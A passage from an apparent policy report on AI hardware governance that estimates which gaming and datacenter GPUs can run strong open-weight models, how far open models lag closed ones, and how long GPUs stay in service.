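If a rule covers only new cards, slower sales delay the replacement of older ones. Replacing 185 million cards would take about four years at the 2025 shipment rate and five and a half years at the rate forecast for 2028. The Steam survey also suggests that turnover is gradual. The newest Nvidia and AMD cards together reached 20% of systems in August 2026, about a year and a half after Nvidia launched its series, and their share was growing by 1.4 percentage points a month.

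### Why proposals exempt consumer cards

In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) make the fullest case for exempting gaming cards. They propose putting a secure processor beside each AI chip to verify or enforce rules about its use. They think consumer cards could "likely" be exempt, as long as governments stop anyone from stockpiling them and manufacturers limit their usefulness in large clusters.

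One reason is that a cluster of gaming cards would be hard to hide. By the numbers above, matching the 100,000 H100s of a leading training run would take about 330,000 high-memory gaming cards, around 5% of all that exist. Buying that many would attract attention, and connecting them well enough to train a model would be another serious obstacle.

Aarne and Petrie accept that criminals or terrorists could still use a few cards to run or adapt models. They don't expect this to be a serious threat, because the secure chips would also protect the parameters of powerful models from theft. But that protection only works while developers keep the parameters private, so the argument is much weaker for open-weight models.

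They also argue more broadly that whoever has more computing power will have better AI to defend against misuse, so they think it is probably enough to govern the most advanced models at any given time. This means using the moving bar. Exempting gaming cards is harder to justify under a fixed bar.

Their last argument is that recalling gaming cards from millions of homes would probably be impossible, and restricting only new cards would do little to stop a criminal, who could use an old one. They conclude that the restrictions wouldn't justify the burden on trade and ordinary buyers. The argument is convincing for the first few years of a rule, when old cards are plentiful, but it gets weaker as those cards wear out.

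Aarne and Petrie also mention the cheaper option of encouraging manufacturers to make more consumer chips like those in game consoles, which make it difficult to run arbitrary software. A small tax on more general chips or on fast networking could encourage this without banning either.

Exempting gaming cards would have little effect on the share of compute that a rule covers. If every datacenter chip at the end of 2026 carried a restriction and no high-memory gaming card did, the rule would still cover about 96% of their combined compute. That share would keep rising as datacenters grew, so a regulator could reach a 90% target without restricting any gaming cards.

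The number of ungoverned cards would never fall to zero, however, because new unrestricted cards would replace old ones as they failed. Each year, manufacturers would sell between 0.8 and 1.7 million new unrestricted cards with at least 24 GB of memory, assuming the shipments forecast for 2028 and today's mix of memory sizes.

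## Working out which GPUs can run strong open models

The roughly 33 million datacenter chips and 7 million high-memory gaming cards can't all run the same models. Anyone can use a GPU's published specifications to estimate which models it can run and how fast.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory required has three parts:

memory = (parameters × bytes per parameter) + working memory + software overhead

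Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The working memory, which engineers call the KV cache, holds intermediate results for every token so far, so the GPU doesn't have to recalculate them each time it adds a token. The cache grows with the context length, which is the amount of text the model is working with, and with the number of users, because each conversation needs its own cache.

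Epoch AI worked through the sum for a 24 GB gaming card in August 2025, assuming a compressed model and a context of about 8,000 tokens:

1. The parameters take up 27 billion × 0.54 bytes, or 14.6 GB.
2. The cache takes up 7.1 GB.
3. The software overhead is about 2.1 GB.
4. The total is 23.8 GB, which just fits.

The same method gives a limit of about 40 billion parameters for the 32 GB RTX 5090.

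These limits are too high for some uses. Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and Epoch AI estimates that 20,000 tokens of output would expand the cache to about 16 GB. The 24 GB card would then have room for a model of only about 11 billion parameters.

Newer designs reduce the cache. The flagship model of Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has 93 layers, and according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, 69 of them use a form of attention whose working memory stays the same size however long the text gets. Another option is to store the cache itself in 8 bits instead of 16. vLLM's *GLM-5.3*, a guide to running a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, estimates that this roughly halves it. (vLLM is a free program that many companies use to run language models.)

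### Quantisation and mixture-of-experts

Quantisation means storing each parameter in fewer bits. GLM-5.3 has about 743 billion parameters, and its size depends heavily on the format.

| Format | Bytes per parameter | Size of GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | About 1,490 GB |
| 8-bit | 1 | About 740 GB |
| Mostly 4-bit | About 0.6 | About 465 GB |

The 4-bit version is more than half the size of the 8-bit one because its makers compressed only part of the model and left the rest at 16 bits. Quantisation also makes a model faster, since the GPU has fewer bytes to read. But it lowers accuracy, which becomes a serious problem much below 4 bits.

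A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. Only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time, but all 2.8 trillion have to be in memory because the next token may use different experts.

A model like this therefore needs as much memory as any other model of its total size, but runs as fast as a much smaller one. Older datacenter chips, which have plenty of memory but slower arithmetic, suit it better than gaming cards do.

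### Estimating speed

To produce one token, a GPU has to read every active parameter from its memory. For a single user, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the maximum speed is roughly:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. An RTX 4090 reads about 1,008 GB a second, so a 14.6 GB model could produce at most 69 tokens a second. With a full 8,000-token context, the card also has to read the 7.1 GB cache, which lowers the limit to 46 tokens a second, still several times faster than most people read.

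When many people use a model at once, the GPU can read the parameters once and apply them to everyone's next token. Total output therefore rises with the number of users until the chip reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed or runs out of memory for the caches. Old chips are at a bigger disadvantage when serving many users or processing a long document than when handling a single conversation.

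If a model is too big for one GPU, the owner can put some of its layers on each of several GPUs, which then work one after another. Little data passes between the GPUs, so ordinary connections are enough, but each user gets roughly the speed of one GPU. Splitting every layer across all the GPUs can be much faster because they read their shares of the model's weights at the same time, but it needs fast links like those inside datacenter servers.

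### Four current models on old and new GPUs

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory for parameters | Read per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B, at 4 bits | 27 billion | 27 billion | 15 GB | 15 GB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, at 8 bits | 321 billion | 18 billion | 329 GB | 18 GB |
| GLM-5.3, at 8 bits | 743 billion | 39 billion | 743 GB | 39 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, mostly at 4 bits | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | About 1,560 GB | About 130 GB |

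The last figure is an estimate. About half of Kimi's active parameters seem to be in experts stored at 4 bits, with the rest stored at 16 bits, so running it requires reading more data per token than its average compression would suggest.

The next table shows the fewest GPUs that could hold each model with 10% of their memory free, and the maximum speed for one user if the GPUs work one after another. The calculations use the manufacturer's published memory and bandwidth. Real speeds are lower than the table's in this arrangement, but higher in servers that split each layer across GPUs.

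| GPU | Qwen3.6 27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (24 GB) | 1 GPU, 69 tokens/s | 16 GPUs, 56 | 35 GPUs, 26 | 73 GPUs, 8 |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 1 GPU, 123 | 12 GPUs, 100 | 26 GPUs, 46 | 55 GPUs, 14 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 1 GPU, 140 | 5 GPUs, 113 | 11 GPUs, 52 | 22 GPUs, 16 |
| H100 (80 GB) | 1 GPU, 229 | 5 GPUs, 186 | 11 GPUs, 86 | 22 GPUs, 26 |
| H200 (141 GB) | 1 GPU, 329 | 3 GPUs, 267 | 6 GPUs, 123 | 13 GPUs, 37 |
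| B300 (288 GB) | 1 GPU, 548 | 2 GPUs, 444 | 3 GPUs, 205 | 7 GPUs, 62 |

Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B is about the largest model that fits on a 24 GB gaming card. The RTX 3090, which Nvidia released in 2020, could run it at up to 64 tokens a second, almost as fast as the RTX 4090. Some owners of the 12 GB RTX 3060, one of the most common gaming cards, could also run it by adding a second 3060, though with a shorter context and at about 25 tokens a second.

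GLM-5.3-Flash fits easily in one ordinary server with eight H100s. Eight 80 GB A100s also have enough memory, but according to vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash*, the Nvidia version of the software supports only Hopper and newer chips, which excludes the A100. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, the model would need about 173 GB and would just fit on eight RTX 4090s.

Because the model uses so few of its parameters for each token, a compressed version might be usable from a desktop computer's main memory. It would read about 10 GB per token, and good desktop memory supplies around 90 GB a second, so the limit would be about 9 tokens a second. That is slow for long tasks but bearable for short answers. The rule that a model must fit in the GPU's own memory is therefore less strict for mixture-of-experts models.

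The full GLM-5.3 runs on a single server with eight H200s or eight 141 GB H20s (a chip Nvidia made for China). On 80 GB chips, it would take two servers.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, in October 2026 and published its parameters in early November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training, and the two models are the same size, so the hardware advice for K3 is a good guide. vLLM's *Kimi K3* recommends at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips, which have the same GPU as the B300, or eight AMD MI350X or MI355X chips.

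Older chips can also hold Kimi K3, but more of them are needed. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that Moonshot's test environment included H200s. Two eight-GPU H200 servers would have enough memory for the model. Three eight-GPU A100 servers would too, but they would need suitable software and would generate only about 16 tokens a second unless the chips shared the work on each layer.

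*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Moonshot's own service ran K3 at 62 tokens a second when it launched in July. This matches the estimate for the B300, but Moonshot's chips were serving many users at once, so the match only confirms that the estimate is in a realistic range.

### Why H100e understates old chips

H100e measures arithmetic performance, which matters most for training models and serving many people. It is a poor guide to whether a chip can run a given model at all.

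| GPU | Compute (H100e) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory per H100e (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 0.14 | 24 | 0.9 | 170 |
| RTX 4090 | 0.33 | 24 | 1.0 | 73 |
| A100 | 0.32 | 80 | 2.0 | 250 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | 640 |
| H100 | 1.00 | 80 | 3.4 | 80 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 141 | 4.8 | 141 |
| B200 | 2.53 | 180 | 8.0 | 71 |
| B300 | 2.53 | 288 | 8.0 | 114 |

An 80 GB A100 does 8-bit arithmetic about a third as fast as an H100, but has the same memory and 60% of the bandwidth. For one person using one model, it is therefore worth well over half an H100. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to meet US export rules, so the chip counts as only 0.15 H100e, but it has more memory and bandwidth than an H100.

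Counting the stock by memory instead of compute changes the total less than these examples suggest, because Nvidia's newer chips also have more memory. Ampere makes up 3% of Nvidia's datacenter stock by compute and roughly 4% to 8% by memory, depending on how many A100s were the 40 GB version. Most of the world's datacenter memory is in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips and other makers' recent chips.

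At an average of about 10 GB each, 185 million gaming cards have around 1.9 billion GB of memory, more than a third as much as the datacenters. But most of that memory is on separate cards with 8 to 16 GB each.

So the answer to "how many GPUs count?" depends on the model:

- For a model like Qwen3.6 27B, the count is most of the 33 million datacenter chips plus 4 to 10 million gaming cards.
- For GLM-5.3-Flash, nearly all the gaming cards drop out, apart from the few whose owners have combined several or are willing to use slow main memory.
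- For Kimi K3.1 Pro, only datacenter chips matter in practice, but most of them still count, since their owners can connect as many as the model needs.

Google's TPUs and other makers' chips count only if software exists to run open models on them. vLLM's guides cover Nvidia and AMD chips and include a version of GLM-5.3-Flash for Huawei's Ascend 950PR.

### How good a model fits on one gaming card

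In August 2025, Epoch AI found that open models running on one top gaming card could match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared the best score of any model at each date with the best score of any open model small enough to run on the top gaming card of the time. The size limit was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. Epoch fitted a straight line to each trend and measured how many months apart the lines were.

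| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of many tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

On GPQA-Diamond, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0 32B, an open model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% in July 2025.

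The four tests are not fully independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond results. Epoch also points out that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The lag was almost twice as long on LM Arena, which fits this objection because users' preferences are harder to prepare for than a fixed set of questions. But small models were also improving faster than the frontier on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80.

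Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, contains no newer measurement of how far models that run on one gaming card lag behind the frontier. If the lag hasn't changed, the best of these models in December 2026 should match frontier models from some point between December 2025 and June 2026. The lag may well be longer for agents, which are models that carry out long, multi-step tasks, because those tasks fill up the context and Epoch's calculation allowed for only 8,000 tokens.

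### The gap between open and closed models

Owners of datacenter chips can run much larger open models, which are closer to the frontier. The most recent measurement of the gap is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which reports how long ago a closed model first reached each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

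By this method, the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters, and the other 29 days have passed since then.

Most other measurements from the past year found a slightly longer gap. Epoch AI found an average gap of 3 months in October 2025 using its own index of capabilities, and 4 months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

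*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. The time roughly halved with each era, and the latest cases took 4.8 and 6 months. These figures measure how quickly others copy a breakthrough, which may differ from the gap between open and closed models on any given day.

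Benchmark tuning affects these results too. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their combined tests, but still preferred Fable for their own work. They attribute this preference partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to how easily developers can train models on tasks that resemble public benchmarks.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, just below Claude Opus 5.5 and well above GPT-6 Astra. But on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they serve real users, it came 13th overall, though first among open models. 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that its ranking was based on more than 17,500 sessions.

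The gap also depends on the skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open models were 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, with GLM-5.3 ahead of the much larger Kimi. Later that month, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. One server of eight H200s can run GLM-5.3, so a rule aimed at cyberattacks would have to count many systems too small to run the strongest open model overall.

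A gap of three to seven months is short compared with the working life of a GPU. Owners of large servers will probably be able to run models as capable as today's best closed models on their own hardware within a year.

### How old GPUs fare under each bar

Epoch's data show how quickly the models that fit on an old GPU can improve. In June 2024, Google's Gemma 2 27B, one of the best models that would fit on a 24 GB card, scored 36% on GPQA-Diamond. Ten months later, Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus scored 69% with about half as many parameters. Someone with a 24 GB graphics card from 2020 could have gotten that improvement by downloading the new model.

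If a rule had begun in December 2026, the fixed bar would have been Kimi K3.1 Pro. No single gaming card can run a model that good today. But closed models reached that level around the start of September 2026, so if Epoch's lag of 6 to 12 months still holds, a model that fits on one gaming card would match Kimi K3.1 Pro between March and September 2027. Several million gaming cards would then pass the bar within the first year of the rule.

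That estimate is probably too early for some abilities. It assumes that developers can match a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with one about 70 to 100 times smaller, and small models have less room for factual knowledge. The benchmark tuning that Epoch warns about would also make small models seem to catch up sooner than they do. Even if catching up takes two or three times as long as estimated, it would happen while most of today's cards still work.

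Under a moving bar, growth in the best models works against old GPUs. Three leading open models came out in successive Julys:

| Released | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion |

That is growth of about 2.6-fold a year. Memory requirements have grown more slowly because developers now release their models in smaller number formats. Moonshot's January 2026 flagship needed about 640 GB, the combined memory of eight 80 GB A100s or H100s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.5*. Its successor, released half a year later, needed almost two and a half times as much.

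According to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), Moonshot plans to make its next flagship larger again and is developing a smaller "Flash" version. If the trend toward larger models continued, the leading open model of July 2028 would have about 19 trillion parameters and need close to 11,000 GB of memory. That would take around 40 B300s or 135 chips with 80 GB each.

A large cloud company could easily connect that many old chips, but a university or small business with one server could not. The moving bar therefore excludes small owners sooner than old hardware. The A100s and H100s in big datacenters would stop counting mainly when running new models on them became too slow or used too much electricity to be worthwhile.

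### Software support and missing number formats

An old GPU may also be unable to run new models because nobody has written software for it. Running a model requires a driver, which lets the operating system use the GPU, and usually CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on its chips. Nvidia eventually stops supporting old generations in both.

vLLM's ready-made package for Kimi K3 requires CUDA 13, which Nvidia released in August 2025 without support for its Volta generation or anything older. That leaves out the V100, Nvidia's main datacenter chip of 2017. Ampere chips still have support. If Nvidia drops the A100 after the same eight years, its support will end around 2028, though Nvidia may keep it longer because so many are in use.

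Some GPUs can still run open models after official support ends. For systems with an older version of CUDA, vLLM's guide suggests upgrading the driver or building the software from source. Volunteers also maintain programs such as llama.cpp, which runs many open models on hardware that Nvidia no longer supports.

Number formats are another obstacle. The A100 can't calculate directly in the 8-bit floating-point format that GLM-5.3 uses, and Hopper chips lack the 4-bit formats that Blackwell introduced. Software can get around this by storing the parameters in the small format and converting them to a larger one just before each calculation. The model still fits in memory, and a single user loses little speed because reading memory takes most of the time. A service with many users loses more because the chip must do its arithmetic in the larger format.

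But someone has to write that conversion for each kind of chip, and developers tend to start with the newest hardware. The 4-bit version of GLM-5.3 in vLLM's guide is only for Blackwell GPUs. Eight A100s have enough memory for a model of that size, but their owner would need a version in an older 4-bit format.

Losing software support would not stop a GPU from running the models it already runs. An owner who keeps copies of the model, the driver and the other software can go on using them for as long as the hardware works. But an old card without support could not run new models, including improved small ones that might otherwise have let it meet a fixed capability threshold.

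## Estimating how long GPUs stay in service

Estimates of how long a GPU lasts range from one year to more than nine, partly because people use "lifetime" to mean three different things:

- The physical lifetime ends when a chip fails and nobody can repair it.
- The economic lifetime ends when running the chip costs more than it earns.
- The accounting lifetime ends when the owner's books have written off the purchase price.

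A company that buys a chip in 2024 might find it unprofitable by 2028 because of better chips, write it off in 2030, and still have a working chip in 2033. The physical lifetime limits how long an ungoverned GPU can be used. The economic lifetime determines when a particular owner unplugs it, but someone else may then buy and use it. Most of the public argument is about the accounting lifetime, which is the least useful of the three for estimating when a chip stops working.

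### What the failure studies counted

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. The laboratory's researchers studied six years of its records in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. Epoch AI draws on that study for its figure of 2.9 years between failures per GPU, on average.

The 2.9-year average makes the GPUs look less reliable than they were. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 19,319 GPUs installed in Titan before 2016 and found that 4,220 of them, or 22%, had one of the two main kinds of failure: an uncorrectable memory error or a lost connection to the rest of the computer. At a constant rate of one failure every 2.9 years, about 64% of GPUs would have failed at least once within three years. Repeat failures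 may explain much of the difference. According to *SSH-Net* (2026), which uses the same data, a single position in Titan could fail several times, but the analysis includes only each GPU's first failure.

The 22% is also too low because the laboratory probably replaced many old GPUs before they failed. Titan's records cover more than 30,000 GPUs in total, so the laboratory must have installed more than 10,000 new ones from 2016 onwards.

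A survival analysis corrects for this by comparing the failures at each age with the number of GPUs still running at that age. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads the results as showing that more than 95% of GPUs in the bottom third of each Titan cabinet, where the cold air came in, survived three years. At six years, survival was above 90% in the best positions and above 60% in the worst. GPUs at the top, which got warmer air, failed sooner.

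Titan also had a defective component. Min and colleagues describe both kinds of failure as typical signs of a failing resistor on the circuit board. Few of the GPUs installed from 2016 onwards failed, though none of them ran for more than about three and a half years. Because Titan ran hot and had a bad component, it is a poor guide to how long an H100 will last.

Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model gives a much longer average. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of that run, with 419 unexpected interruptions. Epoch AI attributes 268 of them to GPUs and calculates the average as follows:

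1. The run used 16,384 H100s for 54 days, or about 885,000 GPU-days.
2. Dividing by 268 gives one failure per 3,300 GPU-days.
3. That is about 9 years per GPU.

Meta's own report attributes 58.7% of the interruptions to GPUs. That would be 246 interruptions, with each GPU running for an average of almost 10 years per interruption. Meta observed the chips for less than two months, so neither figure can show whether they start to wear out in their fifth or sixth year.

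Meta has also published a longer record for the A100. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) covers 11 months on two clusters with about 24,000 A100s in total. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days, and the smaller one had 2.34. Each server has eight GPUs, so this is one failure per GPU every 3.4 years in the larger cluster and every 9.4 years in the smaller one. These figures count every fault that stopped a job, including network and storage faults, so the GPUs themselves failed less often.

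The two clusters had the same basic design, but staff replaced GPUs about three times as often in the larger one. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that its workloads may have been harder on the chips. If so, how long an A100 lasts depends partly on its workload.

### Newer data on H100 and Blackwell chips

A later Meta training job that used about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). Of the 678 interruptions listed in the paper, 214 clearly came from the GPUs, mostly from their memory.

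If each server held eight GPUs, that is one GPU-related interruption per GPU every 30 years. But the paper also projects a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. If the GPUs' share of failures stayed the same, each GPU would have one GPU-related failure every 11 years. Meta had become quicker to isolate malfunctioning GPUs, which lowers the failure rate of the GPUs still in the job without making any GPU last longer.

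The best public data on Blackwell comes from a much smaller system. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 13 GPU hardware failures among 504 B200s in South Korea over 55 days. That is an average of one failure per GPU every 5.8 years, but with so few failures the true average could easily be from 3 to 11 years.

| System | GPUs | Period | What the figure counts | Average years per GPU between events |
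|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | 18,688 | 6 years | GPU failures | 2.9 |
| Meta, larger A100 cluster | About 16,000 | 11 months | Failures from any hardware or system cause | 3.4 |
| Meta, smaller A100 cluster | About 8,000 | 11 months | Failures from any hardware or system cause | 9.4 |
| Meta, Llama 3 (H100) | 16,384 | 54 days | GPU-related interruptions | 9 |
| Meta, later training job | About 32,000 | Not stated | GPU-related interruptions | 11–30 |
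| South Korean cluster (B200) | 504 | 55 days | GPU hardware failures | 5.8 |

Memory may be a weaker point in newer chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. In data mainly from A40s and A100s, memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware. But in Meta's later job, GPU memory was the most common cause of interruptions. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that H100s have memory errors 3.2 times as often per GPU as A100s.

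More frequent errors would shorten lifetimes only if the chips could not recover from them, and usually they can.

### Why an interruption is not a dead chip

Thousands of GPUs work in sync during a training run, so a fault in one can stop them all. Engineers count each stop because it wastes expensive computing time, although the faulty GPU is often working again within the hour.

Memory errors show how this happens on an A100 or H100:

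1. The memory stores extra bits that let the GPU detect errors. If one bit flips, the GPU corrects it and carries on.
2. If two bits flip together, the GPU can't correct them. It ends the program that was using the faulty address and marks that address as unusable.
3. The GPU later replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare one.
4. The training program restarts from its last saved copy.

The second step causes an interruption, but the GPU remains usable. Each memory bank has a limited number of spare rows, and Lablup reports that a GPU needs replacing once a bank has used eight of them for uncorrectable errors.

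Other faults often need no repair either. Lablup lists Nvidia's recommended response to each error code in its cluster. A GPU that loses its connection to the server needs a reboot, one with a faulty link to another GPU needs a reset, and a contained memory error needs only a restart of the program. Nvidia's recommended response was not a new GPU for any of the ten failures with error codes. Cui and colleagues describe a fault on Delta that took 23 hours to clear, mostly because the operators let other jobs on the server finish before rebooting it.

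Software can cause what looks like a hardware failure. In late 2023, a driver bug was the main source of failures in Meta's larger A100 cluster until engineers fixed it. Kokolis and colleagues found that the cluster's failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days within a year. Some peaks followed the introduction of new health checks, which detected problems that had probably existed already.

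A few bad machines also account for many of the interruptions. In Meta's later job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. In the South Korean cluster, one server had three of the ten failures with error codes, and another had two on the same day. Averaging per GPU spreads these repeated interruptions across thousands of healthy chips.

A count based only on error codes can also miss chips that fail. Lablup describes a B200 that gradually replaced 254 rows of its memory without reporting any error code. The server then stopped detecting the chip, and staff had to replace it.

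How much this matters depends on the share of interruptions that are fatal. Nobody has published that share for modern AI chips, but the Llama 3 figures give a sense of the range if the failure rate stays constant:

| Share of GPU failures that are fatal | Chips lost per year | Chips still working after five years |
|---|---|---|
| All | About 11% | 58% |
| Half | About 5.5% | 76% |
| One in four | About 2.8% | 87% |
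| One in ten | About 1.1% | 95% |

Even if every failure permanently disabled a chip, more than half would still work after five years. That share would be lower if failure rates rose as chips aged.

Failure rates at IBM suggest more serious damage. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If that rate is per server, each server has eight GPUs, and every failure destroyed one GPU, IBM would lose 3% to 7.5% of its GPUs a year. The real loss would be smaller, because servers have many other parts that fail.

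### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

A much shorter estimate has spread widely. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reported that an unnamed AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected heavily used GPUs to last one or two years, and three at most. Shilov could not verify the architect's identity but found the claim plausible because modern datacenter GPUs give off 700 watts or more of heat.

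Goedecke traced the quote to screenshots that an anonymous investor posted on social media, which seem to come from a service that pays industry insiders by the hour for interviews. Goedecke points out that such interviews reward people for sounding confident. The architect offered a rough guess with no data, and Goedecke notes that someone who knew Google's actual failure rate would probably have given it.

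Shilov's own figures also count against the claim. The article estimates from the Llama 3 interruptions that about 9% of H100s fail each year, or 27% over three years. At that rate, nearly three-quarters of the chips would last three years without a failure.

There is also evidence of old chips in use:

- Google was running TPUs that were seven to eight years old at full utilisation in late 2025, according to the research firm Alpine Macro, whose analysis Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reported.
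- The head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020.
- Microsoft's Azure cloud has retired GPU types seven to nine years after Nvidia released them. It withdrew the K80, a chip from 2014, in 2023 and the V100, from 2017, in 2025.

Each of these has a weakness. Google and Amazon have an interest in making their hardware look durable. AWS could have replaced individual GPUs while keeping the servers, or drawn on a stock of unused A100s, as Goedecke notes. Azure may have installed some of its K80s and V100s years after their release, so those chips would have been newer than their release dates suggest. But if most GPUs failed within three years, cloud companies could hardly keep offering the same model for seven years, especially after Nvidia had stopped making it.

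The claim is therefore probably wrong as a statement about physical failure. Three years is easier to defend as an economic lifetime.

### The dispute over depreciation

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, as a yearly charge called depreciation. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year on a six-year schedule and $10,000 a year on a three-year one, so a longer schedule makes current profits look better.

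The large cloud companies depreciate their servers over about five to six years. In their annual reports, Alphabet and Microsoft put the life of their servers at six years. Amazon also used six years until January 2025, when it cut the figure to five for some servers because AI technology was developing faster. In the same month, Meta, which buys much the same hardware, lengthened its schedule to five and a half years.

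In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, accused the industry of lengthening these depreciation schedules to inflate profits. He estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Alpine Macro replied that older chips keep their value better than Burry assumed. It argued that new software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, and that answering users' questions often doesn't require the latest hardware. It also expected Chinese buyers to want older chips as long as China's own supply lagged.

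The dispute continued in 2026. Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates put the economic life of AI hardware at about three years (Tully, 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*). By his figures, an H100 earned a profit of $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in his annual letter to shareholders that the company's chips and servers have a useful life of five to six years.

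Brightman agrees that the chips can physically run for much longer. His test is whether a chip's revenue covers its running costs, the cost of capital and a share of the purchase price. That test is sensible for an investor deciding whether to buy a chip, but an owner can't recover the purchase price by switching an old one off. The owner only needs the chip to earn more than it costs to run, or more than a buyer would pay for it.

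Running costs are low compared with the purchase price. If an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it all year costs about $1,000 in electricity, or 11 cents an hour. Staff, space and repairs add to this, but a chip can fail Brightman's test years before it earns less than it costs to run.

### Scarce compute and scarce power

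Whether owners retire old chips depends on what they are short of. If they can't get enough chips, an A100 is worth keeping because it adds to the total work they can do. If they have plenty of new chips but not enough electricity, the A100 takes up power that a better chip could use.

Goedecke compares the A100 with the B100, which reportedly uses twice as much power and does five times the work. An owner with 1,000 A100s and no spare electricity could replace them with 500 B100s and do the work of 2,500 A100s. The A100s might still cover their running costs, but keeping them would mean giving up the larger output. Oak Ridge replaced its Titan supercomputer with the newer Summit for much the same reason, though Titan could have kept running.

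Large cloud companies face both shortages. Brightman argues that limited power forces them to replace hardware so quickly that only about a third of their spending adds capacity. It is hard to believe that chips are physically leaving service that quickly, because replacing every chip sold in 2022 and 2023 would have taken only about 5% of the compute sold in 2026.

That could change as the much larger purchases of 2025 and 2026 age. By 2030, tens of millions of H100e will be four or five years old, and replacing them could free a lot of power. But if AI companies run short of money, Goedecke expects them to keep using their existing chips for six years or longer.

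A power shortage affects large datacenters more than small users. A university's single server of eight A100s needs only several kilowatts, so the university has little reason to throw it away just because a more efficient one exists. Chips that leave a large datacenter may end up with small users like this.

### Three survival curves

A survival curve gives the fraction of chips of a given age that still work. To account for failed chips in its older estimate of Nvidia's total computing power, Epoch AI assumed that chip lifetimes are normally distributed, with a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Five years is roughly the geometric mean of the 3 years suggested by Titan and the 9 years suggested by Llama 3. Epoch also tested means of 3 and 9 years, with the same standard deviation, as low and high cases.

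The fraction surviving to age t is:

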